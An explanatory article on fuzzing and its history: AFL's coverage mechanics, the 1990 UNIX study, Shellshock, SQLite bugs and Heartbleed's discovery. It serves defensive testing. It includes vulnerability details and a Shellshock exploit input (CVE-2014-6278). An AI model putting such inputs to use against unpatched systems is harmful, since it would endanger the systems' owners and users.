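# Fuzzing's Record of Finding Vulnerabilities Nobody Was Looking For

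## What fuzzing does, and how it differs from specification tests and code review

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool, called a fuzzer, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for failures. The inputs need not be random. Software firms fuzz their products before release and attackers fuzz them afterwards, both looking for mistakes that would let an outsider misuse the program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the method by its inputs, which come from a range that extends beyond what the program's developers expected.

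A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. A photo viewer that closes when someone opens a damaged file may have only a bug, but it has a vulnerability if a stranger can send a picture that makes it run the stranger's commands. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes outside the block of memory it reserved, such as by writing a 101st item into a list with room for 100, or keeps using a block after giving it back. C and C++ do not prevent these errors, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its guidelines on software testing that even a minor memory error can let an attacker steal data or gain extra privileges. A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE, an identifier in a shared catalogue. For example, CVE-2014-0160 identifies Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

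### The fuzzing loop

Suppose the program under test is an image reader. Someone first writes a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the reader's decoding function. That person also supplies seeds, the starting inputs, perhaps a dozen small valid pictures. The seeds are the beginning of the corpus, the collection of inputs that the fuzzer keeps and draws on. Then the loop starts:

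1. The fuzzer chooses an input from the corpus.
2. It alters the input, for instance by flipping a bit, deleting a byte or splicing in part of another picture.
3. It runs the image reader on the result.
4. It applies the oracle, the rule that decides whether the run went wrong. The simplest oracle is "the program crashed or hung"; a disagreement between two programs that should give the same answer can serve too.
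5. It saves an input that caused a failure for a person to examine. Of the rest, it keeps the promising ones in the corpus and discards the others.

In coverage-guided fuzzing, coverage means the parts of the program that have run on the inputs so far. A corpus of grey pictures, for example, leaves the colour-handling code uncovered. An input is "promising" if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer adds promising inputs to the corpus and discards the rest.

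An example in the documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, shows how much this rule helps. The test function crashes only if its input begins with "HI!", and a random three-character guess has one chance in 16,777,216 of being right. The fuzzer started with an empty corpus, kept new inputs at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 because each ran new code, and built "HI!" from them. Keeping these inputs let it make a few easier guesses instead of having to guess all three characters at once.

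Mutation-based fuzzing alters existing inputs. Grammar-based fuzzing builds inputs from a written description of the format, which takes more work but reaches deeper into some programs. NIST gives the example of a date field, where random characters almost never form a valid date, so the code for leap centuries is unlikely to run.

A crash oracle misses errors that don't crash the program. For example, a program can read one byte past the end of a buffer and keep running. Sanitizers are compiler features that turn these silent errors into visible crashes. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* does this for invalid memory accesses, stopping the program at the stray read and printing the line of code responsible. It typically halves the program's speed, and an error it reports is almost certainly real. Not every failure is a vulnerability, though. Google's *Glossary* for its fuzzing system lists buffer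 overflows as security vulnerabilities, but puts timeouts and null-pointer crashes under other crash types.

### One faulty line, checked three ways

Suppose an image reader stores one byte per pixel. It reads the width and height, each a 32-bit number, from the file's header and reserves memory with `buffer = malloc(width * height)`. It then sets every pixel to white before decoding the picture.

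A 32-bit result can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. When a product is larger, the computer keeps only the remainder after division by 4,294,967,296. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,536 high has 4,294,967,296 pixels, so the remainder is 0. The program reserves an empty buffer and writes the first white pixel outside it. An attacker who can also choose the pixel values can choose what overwrites the neighbouring memory.

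In specification-based testing, a tester reads the written description of the format and derives inputs with known correct outputs. A 640 by 480 picture passes. A careful tester also tries the limits, but the largest permitted width with a height of 1 gives 4,294,967,295 pixels, which just fits, so that test passes too on a machine with enough memory. Only a test that makes both numbers large will fail, and the format's description does not single out that combination, because the limit comes from the program's arithmetic. NIST gives a similar example of a program that must handle up to a million items and whose programmer chose a fixed table for the first 100. The important tests use 99, 100 and 101 items, but a tester would not learn that from the requirements. NIST also points to tests that try combinations of input values, which could well catch the faulty line, though it is easy to miss.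 Measuring coverage would not help, since the 640 by 480 picture already runs that line.

Code review means that someone other than the author reads the code. The reviewer sees width times height, which is the correct formula for an area. The code is wrong because of the declared size of the two numbers, which may be in another file. A reviewer who asks whether the product can exceed 32 bits will find the bug in a minute, but has to think of asking. Review catches some security bugs and misses others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021) studied Google's Chromium OS, where review is mandatory. It searched 404,878 reviews and identified 516 that had caught a security defect. It also used the project's bug records to identify another 239 defects that had escaped review. The two numbers come from separate searches, so their ratio is not a detection rate.

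Suppose the fuzzer starts with the 640 by 480 picture as a seed. The header stores the width in four bytes: 0, 0, 2, 128. If a mutation changes the first byte to 8, the width becomes 134,218,368 and the true product 64,424,816,640. Its 32-bit remainder is 307,200, exactly the buffer size the original picture needed. The reader reserves that buffer and starts writing a row 134 million pixels wide into it. Any nonzero value in that first byte would push the product past the 32-bit limit. Of all possible pairs of 32-bit widths and heights, fewer than one in 100 million have a product that fits. People who write and test image readers think of the sizes of real pictures, which make up almost none of these pairs.

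The fuzzer needed no theory about arithmetic, but it did need a developer's help. PNG files carry a checksum for each section, so a PNG reader that verifies them would reject the altered header before doing the multiplication. Developers have to know to make a special build with such checks switched off, as LLVM advises.

Real programs contain similar bugs. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, fuzzed ten long-established Linux utilities, including the file-transfer program tnftp. A tnftp macro can refer to its arguments by number. Given `$22222222222`, the program overflows a signed 32-bit integer and ends up with a negative argument number. The code's bounds check rejects only numbers that are too large, so the negative number passes and the program crashes on an out-of-bounds access. A reviewer skimming that code would have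 seen a bounds check and might well have missed the bug.

The same study offers a rare direct comparison of the methods. An AI coding system, Claude Code, rewrote all ten utilities from their manuals, with tests derived from the manuals and repeated audits, including a security audit that could use sanitizers. Fuzzing was not allowed until the end, when both sets of programs were fuzzed. Of 24 distinct failures, 19 were in the established versions and five in the rewrites, and three of those five originated in shared libraries. Thorough testing and auditing had therefore left little for a fuzzer to find, but they had missed other faults. The rewritten `less`, a program for viewing text, accepted eleven command-line options and ignored them, which went unnoticed through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would also have missed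 this, because ignoring an option doesn't cause a crash.

### The 1990 experiment

Programmers knew as early as the 1950s that random input could expose faults. The inputs then were punch cards, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The name and the systematic method come from the University of Wisconsin. On a stormy night, a member of Barton Miller's group was working from home over a telephone line, and rain on the line inserted stray characters into his commands. Unlike the noise, the crashes it caused in standard programs were a surprise.

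Miller, Fredriksen and So began testing UNIX utilities in the fall of 1988, and *Communications of the ACM* published the results in December 1990. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), describes a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, with or without unprintable characters and zero bytes. A second program fed the streams to utilities that expect a person at a terminal. They tested 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of UNIX, though they tried only a single utility on one of the seven. They counted a run as a failure only if the program crashed or hung, and did not check whether the output was right.

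| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX, 4.3BSD | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun, SunOS | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP, 4.3BSD | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Intel 386, SCO Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM PS/2, AIX 1.1 | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent, Dynix | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

IBM had put AIX through commercial product testing, but it did hardly better than the other systems. Miller and colleagues concluded from this that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find. One tested product is weak evidence for such a general claim, though later work has mostly supported it. Miller and colleagues also wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in any program.

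Most of the causes were ordinary mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array or calling `gets()`, an input routine that cannot check whether its buffer is full. The Internet worm of 1988 had spread through the same routine, which `ftp` and `telnet` still used.

The input `!o%8f` crashed the command shell csh. It makes csh look for an earlier command beginning with "o%8f". When csh finds none, it puts those characters in an error message and passes the message to a printing routine, which treats `%8f` as an instruction to print a number, but no number has been supplied. Both parts of csh worked as intended, and the fault lay in the assumption that error messages were always safe to print.

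Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, recall that the paper received "outright hostile and insulting" reviews. They reran the experiment with updated versions of the old tools and found failures in 12% of the utilities they tested on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. Some of the bugs had been in the code for years.

### Three meanings of "nobody was looking"

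It is tempting to describe all these bugs as ones that nobody was looking for, but the phrase covers at least three situations.

Sometimes a flaw goes unnoticed because no one suspected that kind of flaw. The csh programmers, for example, had probably not considered that an error message could act as a set of instructions, and checking array lengths carefully would not have prevented the crash. In other cases the kind of flaw is familiar, but no one suspected that piece of code. Buffer overflows were notorious after the worm, yet few people would have looked for them in a program that underlines text, one of the utilities that crashed. And sometimes people looked for flaws and missed them, as IBM's testers presumably did with AIX.

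A fuzzer deserves less credit for finding bugs that people already knew about and left alone. In a message that McVoy (2022) quotes, Doug McIlroy, one of the original UNIX developers, recalls that years before the Wisconsin study his colleague Dennis Ritchie fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many crashed, and nobody was surprised or tried to fix them. Ritchie was demonstrating one flaw he already understood, but McIlroy (2022) points out in *Has this been discussed on-list* that the Wisconsin inputs could expose others. Ordinary users also knew of bugs. When Miller's group surveyed its own department, all but one of those who answered had run into bugs they never reported.

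These three meanings support different conclusions, so each case from 2014 to 2026 has to be judged against them. A familiar flaw in a neglected file shows that fuzzing takes little enough effort to use on code where no expert would spend a week. A case shows that fuzzing can find a kind of flaw no one had imagined only if the oracle registered the failure without anyone having described it beforehand. If experts had already searched the same code, the conclusion depends on what they were searching for and how hard they tried, which we can't learn from the crash itself.

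## AFL's first finds in Bash and in well-reviewed parsers

In the early 2010s, most fuzzers either mutated files blindly, and so found only the most obvious bugs, or relied on a written description of the input format. *Fuzzing with american fuzzy lop* (Böck, 2015) describes american fuzzy lop (AFL), a free tool that needed no such description and still reached code deep inside programs. Michał Zalewski of Google's security team released it in 2013. Few people had heard of it until September 2014, when it found two severe flaws in Bash, the standard command shell on most Linux systems, days after specialists had patched the shell.

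### How AFL decides which inputs to keep

AFL is coverage-guided, and what it counts as new is a transition, meaning a step from one block of code to another. Zalewski explained the bookkeeping in notes that survive as AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*. (AFL++ is a successor to AFL that other programmers maintain.)

The user first recompiles the program with a compiler wrapper that gives each block of code a random number and adds a few instructions to it. The program shares a table of 65,536 one-byte counters with AFL. Whenever the program enters a block, the added instructions take the exclusive-or of that block's number and half the number of the block that ran just before it, then add one to the counter at the resulting position.

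The halving preserves the direction of a step between two blocks. Suppose block A has the number 12 and block B has 10. A step from A to B combines 10 with 6 and adds one to counter 12. A step from B to A combines 12 with 5 and adds one to counter 9. Without the halving, both steps would add one to counter 6.

A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and another through A, B, D, C, E cover the same blocks, but the second contains three transitions that the first lacks. Zalewski reasoned that security flaws come more often from an unexpected transition than from merely reaching a new block. AFL counts transitions in a table small enough to check in microseconds. Because the table is so small, about 14% of transitions share a counter with another in a program the size of the database SQLite.

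After each run, AFL sorts its count for each code transition into one of eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It saves the input if the run produced a new transition or moved a known one into a new range. An input can therefore be saved for making a loop run twice instead of once, but not for raising the number of passes from 47 to 48.

AFL adds saved inputs to a queue, which is its corpus, and keeps the inputs they came from. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and evolved it for maximum coverage, which did hardly better than blind mutation in Zalewski's tests. The queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, most of them saved because a transition's hit count changed. From time to time, AFL picks a smaller set of short, fast inputs that still cover every transition and spends most of its effort on those.

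AFL starts with deterministic mutations, flipping an input's bits in sequence, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest signed integer. Then it applies several random changes at once, such as inserting and deleting bytes, and splices parts of two queue entries together.

To measure what each part of this contributed, Zalewski fuzzed GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to text files, using a dummy text file as the starting input.

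| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks reached | Transitions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one round | 182 | 205 |
| Nothing, many rounds | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New transitions | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New transitions and count ranges (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

The longer blind run had roughly as many executions as the guided ones, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference. But Zalewski, who wrote AFL, tested only one program, and coverage is only a means to finding bugs. When he counted crashes in a second comparison, with the random stages switched off, AFL's full method found one and the other methods found none.

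### The four-byte marker

Keeping partial successes, as in the "HI!" example, helps only if the program checks the characters one at a time.

Suppose a parser rejects any file that doesn't begin with the four bytes `MARK`. Four bytes can take 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, values, so random guessing needs about that many tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

Now suppose the parser checks the marker one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each, and tests the A only if the M is right. AFL starts from `0000` and replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value, so it has one chance in 4 × 256 = 1,024 of producing `M000`. That input takes a new branch, so AFL keeps it and mutates it further. Each later byte also takes about 1,024 tries, so the whole marker takes about 4,096 tries, or four seconds. This estimate ignores the time AFL spends on other queue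 entries. In a longer file, most mutations would hit the wrong place, but even a 1,000-byte file would need only about a million tries, which take under 20 minutes.

But a programmer can also load the four bytes as a single 32-bit number and compare it with the marker. Then `M000` and even `MAR0` fail in the same way as `0000`. None of them produces a new transition, so AFL keeps none of them and again needs 4.3 billion tries.

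A person can help by putting the marker in a seed, a grammar, or a dictionary (a list of strings for the fuzzer to paste into inputs). AFL++ later added an option that splits large comparisons into smaller ones.

Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes a favourable case for AFL. He gave it a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it fuzz djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG pictures. djpeg rejected the file. Within about a millisecond AFL had tried a first byte of 0xFF, which djpeg also rejected, but by a slightly different path through its code. AFL kept that input and soon found 0xD8 for the second byte, which completed a valid JPEG header. After several hundred million runs, about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced a complete picture, which was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Starting from that picture, AFL quickly produced more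 varied ones.

AFL had no built-in knowledge of JPEG, yet it produced a valid picture from the seed "hello" in six hours. Zalewski didn't expect it to do the same for PNG pictures or non-trivial web pages, because of checks that compare many bytes at once. For real work, a valid picture is a better seed because it saves those six hours.

### Shellshock

Bash is a command shell, a program that reads commands and runs them. Programs on Unix-like systems pass one another environment variables, which are named pieces of text holding things such as the user's language. An obscure Bash feature uses these variables to pass a function, a small named script, from one copy of Bash to another. In 2014, Bash treated any variable whose value began with `() {` as a function definition, but it didn't stop at the end of the definition and ran any commands that came after it.

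Web servers often copy parts of a visitor's request into environment variables before they start other programs. If one of those programs was Bash, a stranger could take over the server by putting commands in a request. In *Shellshock*, Wheeler (2014) traces the vulnerable code to August 1989, so the flaw was 25 years old.

Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock on 12 September 2014 without a fuzzer. He recalls in *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found* (2014) that he had neither read Bash's code nor seen an attack. He had reported a different flaw involving environment variables in July, and he was thinking about a common setting of the remote-login program ssh that lets a client set any variable whose name starts with `LC_`. He vaguely remembered that Bash passed functions in variables. He nearly dismissed the idea, but then wondered how Bash read the functions back in, and a few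 test commands confirmed his suspicion.

Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, wrote a patch that same day, but it was easy to bypass, according to *Re: Shellshock timeline* (Chazelas, 2014). Ramey, Chazelas and the security teams of several Linux distributions revised it in private and, on 24 September, released a version that made Bash stop at the end of the function definition. Bash still ran its whole parser on any variable that began with `() {`, and nobody had designed that parser to withstand attackers. Florian Weimer had suggested, the day after Chazelas's report, ways to shield it. Others worried about compatibility and delay, and the group put the matter off, "assuming (wrongly) that the parser would hold" (Chazelas, 2014, *Re: Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*).

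The patch held for about seven hours before Tavis Ormandy of Google published an input that got past it. Weimer and Todd Sabin found two memory errors in the parser soon afterwards. This brought the total to four CVEs, including the original flaw.

Zalewski meanwhile ran AFL on the same parser. His harness was a small program that put each generated text into an environment variable and started Bash. The only seed was a short valid definition, `() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }`. Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, reports that the standard version of AFL ran for a couple of hours on a single core. It found three of the four known CVEs and two new flaws, both of which bypassed the 24 September patch.

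CVE-2014-6277 is a memory error. When a function contains a certain malformed redirection, Bash leaves a pointer unset and later uses whatever value is there. On many Linux systems an attacker could choose that value. The error makes Bash crash, so a fuzzer can detect it with its ordinary check for crashes.

CVE-2014-6278 is worse, and exploiting it doesn't require crashing Bash. Bash misparses the input `() { _; } >_[$($())] { echo hi mom; id; }` and runs the commands in the last pair of braces, much as in the original Shellshock. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes would have missed it. It is also hard to write a general rule that classifies this as a failure, because Bash is meant to run commands. Crispin Cowan, a security researcher, told Wheeler that command injection is much harder to detect than memory corruption.

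Zalewski therefore watched for more than crashes. In *Re: Healing the bash fork* (2014), he gives the signs of failure as a new file, a new child process, or a crash. Bash has no reason to create files or start other programs when it is only reading in a function, so either event means that text has turned into commands. The seed also helped, since `>bar` creates a file named "bar" if Bash runs it. Zalewski lists the signs for the Bash flaws as a group, so it is not certain which one exposed CVE-2014-6278, but it was probably a file or a child process. He could find the flaw without knowing how the parser might be made to run commands, as long as he knew that it shouldn't run them.

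AFL may deserve only part of the credit, because Chazelas had already shown everyone where to look, and other researchers had found three more bugs in the parser within days. Zalewski thought that a manual audit, or even a security-minded reader with a book on Bash, would also have had a good chance of finding the original flaw. He told Wheeler that the bug was in a place where he "certainly wouldn't think to look", and that auditing Bash had seemed no better a use of time than auditing `uname`, a command that prints the system's name. Fuzzers existed for most of those 25 years, but to find Shellshock, someone would have had to feed a fuzzer's output into environment variables and treat the execution of a command as a failure. It's hard to see why anyone would have done so before Chazelas.

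Shellshock is poor evidence that fuzzing finds dangers in places nobody suspects, because Bash's parser was already under suspicion when AFL was run on it. It is better evidence that fuzzing can find flaws that reviewers miss in suspect code. The people who prepared the patch had almost two weeks, and some of them reviewed the parser, but they missed a flaw about as easy to exploit as the one they were fixing. AFL found it in an afternoon of computing. The review was hardly thorough, since they were under pressure and mainly wanted to close the known hole, but AFL's search wasn't thorough either.

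Weimer proposed the lasting fix, in which Bash accepts functions only from variables with specially formed names that outsiders normally can't choose. Ramey adopted a version of it on 27 September. Four days later, Böck (2014), in *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)*, showed that both of AFL's inputs still triggered bugs in a fully patched Bash if the user supplied them directly. These bugs were probably no longer vulnerabilities.

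### SQLite and cryptographic software

Nobody had recently pointed out a hole in SQLite, a small database built into many other programs. It had a reputation for exceptional testing, and people had fuzzed it before. Zalewski's first attempt, described in *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015), used one trivial seed that creates a table, inserts a number and reads it back. He also spent five minutes copying the reserved words of SQL, the database's query language, into a dictionary. AFL reconstructed much of SQL's grammar by combining these words at random and keeping the combinations that reached new code.

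That found some bugs. Then Zalewski remembered that SQLite's developers had written a large collection of test cases by hand. He extracted the SQL from them, removed the redundant ones and restarted AFL from about 550 files averaging 220 bytes. AFL very quickly found 22 crashing inputs, whose causes included uninitialised pointers and buffer overflows on both the heap and the stack. One input, which a tester would be unlikely to write on purpose, builds a full-text search index in descending order, adds a row numbered -1 and a few others, and searches for `0*o`.

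Zalewski put his own effort at about 30 minutes, which leaves out the years of work in the developers' tests. Those tests supplied most of the knowledge of SQL. They check that SQLite answers sensible queries correctly, and AFL altered them to produce nonsensical ones.

People had searched SQLite's code hard and still missed flaws of a familiar kind. Richard Hipp, SQLite's main developer, fixed each one within hours of the report, and version 3.8.9 included the fixes. The Fuzzing Project's *Two invalid read errors / heap overflows in SQLite (TFPA 006/2015)* (2015) describes two more memory errors in that version, one in the code that reads commands and one in the code that reads database files. SQLite's developers later set up AFL themselves and kept Zalewski's test set as an alternative starting point.

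AFL also found bugs in cryptographic and network software, including OpenSSL, GnuPG and OpenSSH. Böck mentions two flaws in BIND, a widely used server for looking up internet addresses, that would have let an attacker crash it remotely. Joshua Drake used AFL to find some of the flaws he discovered in Stagefright, Android's media library, but first had to port it to Linux. Böck doesn't describe earlier testing of these programs, so they are weaker evidence than SQLite. He also rediscovered Heartbleed with AFL, but only after the flaw was public, and he warns that it is easy to find a bug if one knows where to look.

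### Image libraries

The Independent JPEG Group's JPEG library had perhaps the best record of any program in this section. In *bugs in IJG jpeg6b & libjpeg-turbo* (2013), Zalewski could not recall a report of a serious vulnerability in it since 1998, "despite countless fuzzing efforts". He then described a flaw in how it handles colour JPEGs, which store brightness and colour separately. If a file contains the colour data but lacks the brightness data, the library uses memory it has never filled, and the previous contents of that memory end up in the picture. The same flaw affected libjpeg-turbo, a faster version of the library. Zalewski's demonstration worked in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and he counts both libraries among AFL's finds.

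Nothing crashes in such a case, and AddressSanitizer doesn't report an error because the program is reading memory it is allowed to read. But a file should produce the same picture every time, and leftover memory usually makes the pictures differ. AFL produced the strange files, and a separate check found the fault. For a similar flaw in Firefox, *Uninit memory disclosure via truncated images in Firefox* (Zalewski, 2014) describes a web page that draws each of the fuzzer's pictures and reads the result back for examination.

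Programmers had introduced that Firefox flaw only a few versions earlier, while reorganising the browser's memory management, so it had not survived years of testing. In October 2014 Zalewski reported another Firefox flaw, in the handling of malformed GIFs, and Mozilla's *Further uninitialized memory use during GIF rendering* (2014) rates its impact as high. At about the same time, he published an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. He explains in *two browser mem disclosure bugs (CVE-2014-1580 and CVE-something-or-other)* that 90 days had passed without evident progress and that anyone could find the flaw with a free fuzzer.

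When the security firm X41 D-Sec (2023) audited the JPEG library libjpeg-turbo a decade later, fuzzing found three more issues, though the library had changed in the meantime.

While investigating the missing-brightness flaw, Zalewski learned that it had already been reported. According to the copy of his advisory in CXSecurity's *IJG jpeg6b / libjpeg-turbo Uninitialized Memory*, someone had described the same problem in 2003 to the developers of Ghostscript, a program that displays and prints documents. The developers wrote a patch to correct the rendering, but nobody recognised the problem as a security flaw, and it remained in the JPEG library for another ten years.

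## How Heartbleed was found, and whether fuzzing could have found it sooner

Heartbleed also leaked leftover memory, mostly from web servers. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that many sites use to encrypt connections with the TLS protocol (formerly SSL). Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could read pieces of its memory, which might hold passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) lists Google, Yahoo and Netflix among the affected sites. One breach that began with Heartbleed affected an estimated 4.5 million hospital patients.

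### A length that OpenSSL trusted

One end of a TLS connection can send a heartbeat to check that the other end is still there. The IETF standard *RFC 6520* defines two kinds of heartbeat message, a request and a response. A request consists of one byte for the type, two bytes for the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. The response repeats the payload.

If the payload is "ping" and the stated length is 4, OpenSSL copies four bytes from the request into its reply. If an attacker sends "ping" but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes, OpenSSL copies 65,535 bytes, starting with "ping" and including whatever follows it in memory.

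OpenSSL had already recorded how many bytes arrived. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2014) quotes the missing check, `if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)`, which adds up the sizes of the message's parts, using the payload length the sender claimed, and compares the sum with that record. For the normal "ping" message, the sum is 23, which matches the message's size. For the attacker's message, it is 65,554, which is more than the number of bytes that arrived, so OpenSSL should drop the message.

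Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the heartbeat code, said afterwards that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length", as Vamosi recalls in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. The code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, according to *Heartbleed*, a talk from Finland's national cyber security centre (Sovanto, 2014). OpenSSL disclosed and fixed the flaw on 7 April 2014. After updating the software, sites also had to replace their keys and certificates, and users had to change their passwords, as Schneier (2014) explains in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*.

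### Why review, tests and static analysis missed it

Someone other than Seggelmann reviewed the code before OpenSSL accepted it. The code correctly handled every message with an accurate length field, so the reviewer would have had to notice that a check was missing. Kaminsky still thought it alarming that such a plain mistake took years to find, given that the length field was visible in the patch. Wheeler suggests giving reviewers a checklist that makes them show where the program validates each field an outsider controls.

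Most test suites check that correct input gives correct output. So does interoperability testing, which connects two implementations of a protocol, since both are written to follow its rules. Measuring coverage would not have helped either, because it shows which existing lines the tests didn't run and can't reveal a missing line.

A different kind of specification-based test would have caught Heartbleed. The image reader in the first section failed because of a limit that its format's description did not mention, but the heartbeat standard requires a receiver to silently discard a message whose stated payload length is too large, a rule that *TLS & DTLS Heartbeat Extension* restates. A tester who went through the standard and broke each rule in turn would have sent such a message and noticed the bug when OpenSSL replied. This test needs no sanitizer and no prior reason to suspect OpenSSL.

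Static analysis tools inspect code without running it. They mark data from outsiders as "tainted" and follow it through the program to places where it could do harm, such as the length given to a memory copy. Coverity, a widely used analyser, had scanned OpenSSL and missed Heartbleed. Its makers' account, Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with static analysis*, says that changing the settings made no difference, because the path from the network to the faulty copy was too convoluted to follow. Paul Anderson ran a rival tool, CodeSonar, as soon as he heard the news, and it missed the bug too. Wheeler adds that a third, Klocwork, would have needed special configuration to find it. He also relays a report from someone at a government laboratory that CQual++, a free tool, found Heartbleed after its disclosure where proprietary tools had not. The same person described CQual++ as difficult to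 run.

Coverity's engineers then noticed a byte swap close to the bug. Network protocols usually send the most significant byte of a number first, while most computers store it last, so programs swap the bytes of numbers that arrive from a network. The engineers made the tool treat a swapped number as tainted and warn if the number reached a dangerous operation unchecked. The new rule flagged Heartbleed. Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) describes applying the same idea with a free analyser. According to Lippert's *Heartbleed and static analysis*, Coverity soon shipped a checker for such defects.

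Anderson thought the rule was clever but fragile. In GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar*, he points out that programmers can write a byte swap in a dozen or more ways, and that some computers don't need one. GrammaTech instead resumed work on a more general check for tainted data, which it had begun before Heartbleed. The prototype had missed some of the ways taint spreads, and its default settings favoured speed over thoroughness. After repairs, the check found Heartbleed, at first in a subset of OpenSSL, but was still experimental.

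The computer scientist John Regehr points out in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed* that it is easy to build a tool that flags Heartbleed, since a tool that flags every line will do it. The hard part is keeping false alarms rare across many programs. Coverity's rule raised a handful of other warnings in OpenSSL, which Coverity's makers believed or hoped were false. The developers of FreeRADIUS, a server that handles network logins, now mark one of their byte-reading functions so that Coverity won't treat its data as tainted.

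### Two discoveries within two weeks

Neel Mehta of Google's security team was the first to find Heartbleed, on 21 March 2014 by Wheeler's dating, and he found it by reading the code. He had been auditing OpenSSL's TLS code "line by line", according to *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). Two other encryption libraries had recently turned out to have serious flaws, Apple's in February and GnuTLS in March, and he wondered what state the rest were in. He was looking for flaws, though apparently not for any particular kind.

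Some later accounts credit fuzzing with both finds. *The Fuzzing Files*, published by ForAllSecure, which sells a fuzzer, describes two teams that independently fuzzed OpenSSL, but it also quotes Mehta on his line-by-line audit. Google found the bug through code review, though this review was much slower and more expert than the one that had let the bug in.

The other discovery did come from a fuzzer. Codenomicon, a Finnish company, sold a grammar-based fuzzer for network protocols, called Defensics. On 3 April, Antti Karjalainen and Riku Hietamäki were working on Safeguard, an addition that examined a server's replies. An earlier flaw in another program had inspired it. A Codenomicon engineer had realised that a fuzzer could catch such flaws if it noticed when a server let it skip a stage of the protocol. By 2014 Safeguard made four checks on TLS, which Codenomicon described to Wheeler:

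- Authentication bypass: does the server grant access to someone who lacks the right credentials?
- Weak encryption: does it accept an algorithm known to be weak?
- Amplification: does a small message draw a very large reply?
- Data leakage: if the reply is unusually large, does its content look like something that shouldn't be there?

For the amplification check, Safeguard first exchanged valid messages with the server and recorded the ratio of reply size to request size. It then computed the same ratio for each malformed message. The main concern was attackers who send small requests with a victim's address forged as the sender, so that servers flood the victim with large replies. A normal heartbeat gets a reply of about its own size, whereas the 23-byte attack above gets one about 2,850 times as large. The leakage check then measured how random the reply's content was and searched it for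 strings that suggest a leak. Heartbleed triggered the amplification warning and then the leakage alarm.

In Business Insider's article about the Codenomicon engineers, Karjalainen said that he first noticed something wrong after adding support for heartbeats, when one reply was "unusually large". He and Hietamäki tried another test, and the server returned as much memory as they asked for. So the fuzzer had only just gained both the ability to generate heartbeats and a rule for recognising a bad reply. It would probably have missed the bug if it had lacked either one.

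The Finnish centre reproduced the leak that night and had extracted a private key by 02:45. When it reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 7 April, Mehta had already done so. OpenSSL suspected that word was spreading and disclosed the flaw within hours. Sovanto attributes the near-simultaneous finds to interest aroused by the Apple and GnuTLS flaws. That fits Mehta's account well but Codenomicon's less well, since its engineers were trying out a new feature when they found the flaw.

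Zalewski, AFL's author, later described Codenomicon's unorthodox check as "a bit more like a lucky coincidence". The timing was lucky, but Codenomicon had deliberately built the check to detect leaked data without knowing where a leak might be. Rauli Kaksonen, who worked there at the time, told Vamosi that Heartbleed was a new kind of vulnerability and that he wouldn't expect automation to find the next new kind. Wheeler, however, classes it as a well-known kind of memory error that many tools specifically look for. Programmers had known about reading past the end of a buffer for decades. Heartbleed was unusual for fuzzing because the fuzzer had to check the contents of the reply to detect the error.

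### Why nothing crashed

An operating system gives a program memory in large regions, and the processor stops the program only if it touches an address outside them. The bytes after a heartbeat message are normally inside those regions, so OpenSSL can read them without an error. A stray read also changes nothing, whereas a stray write often damages data the program needs and crashes it later. Some common defences check whether a known value placed after a buffer has changed, so they can't detect stray reads. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes could have sent the attack thousands of times and recorded each run as normal.

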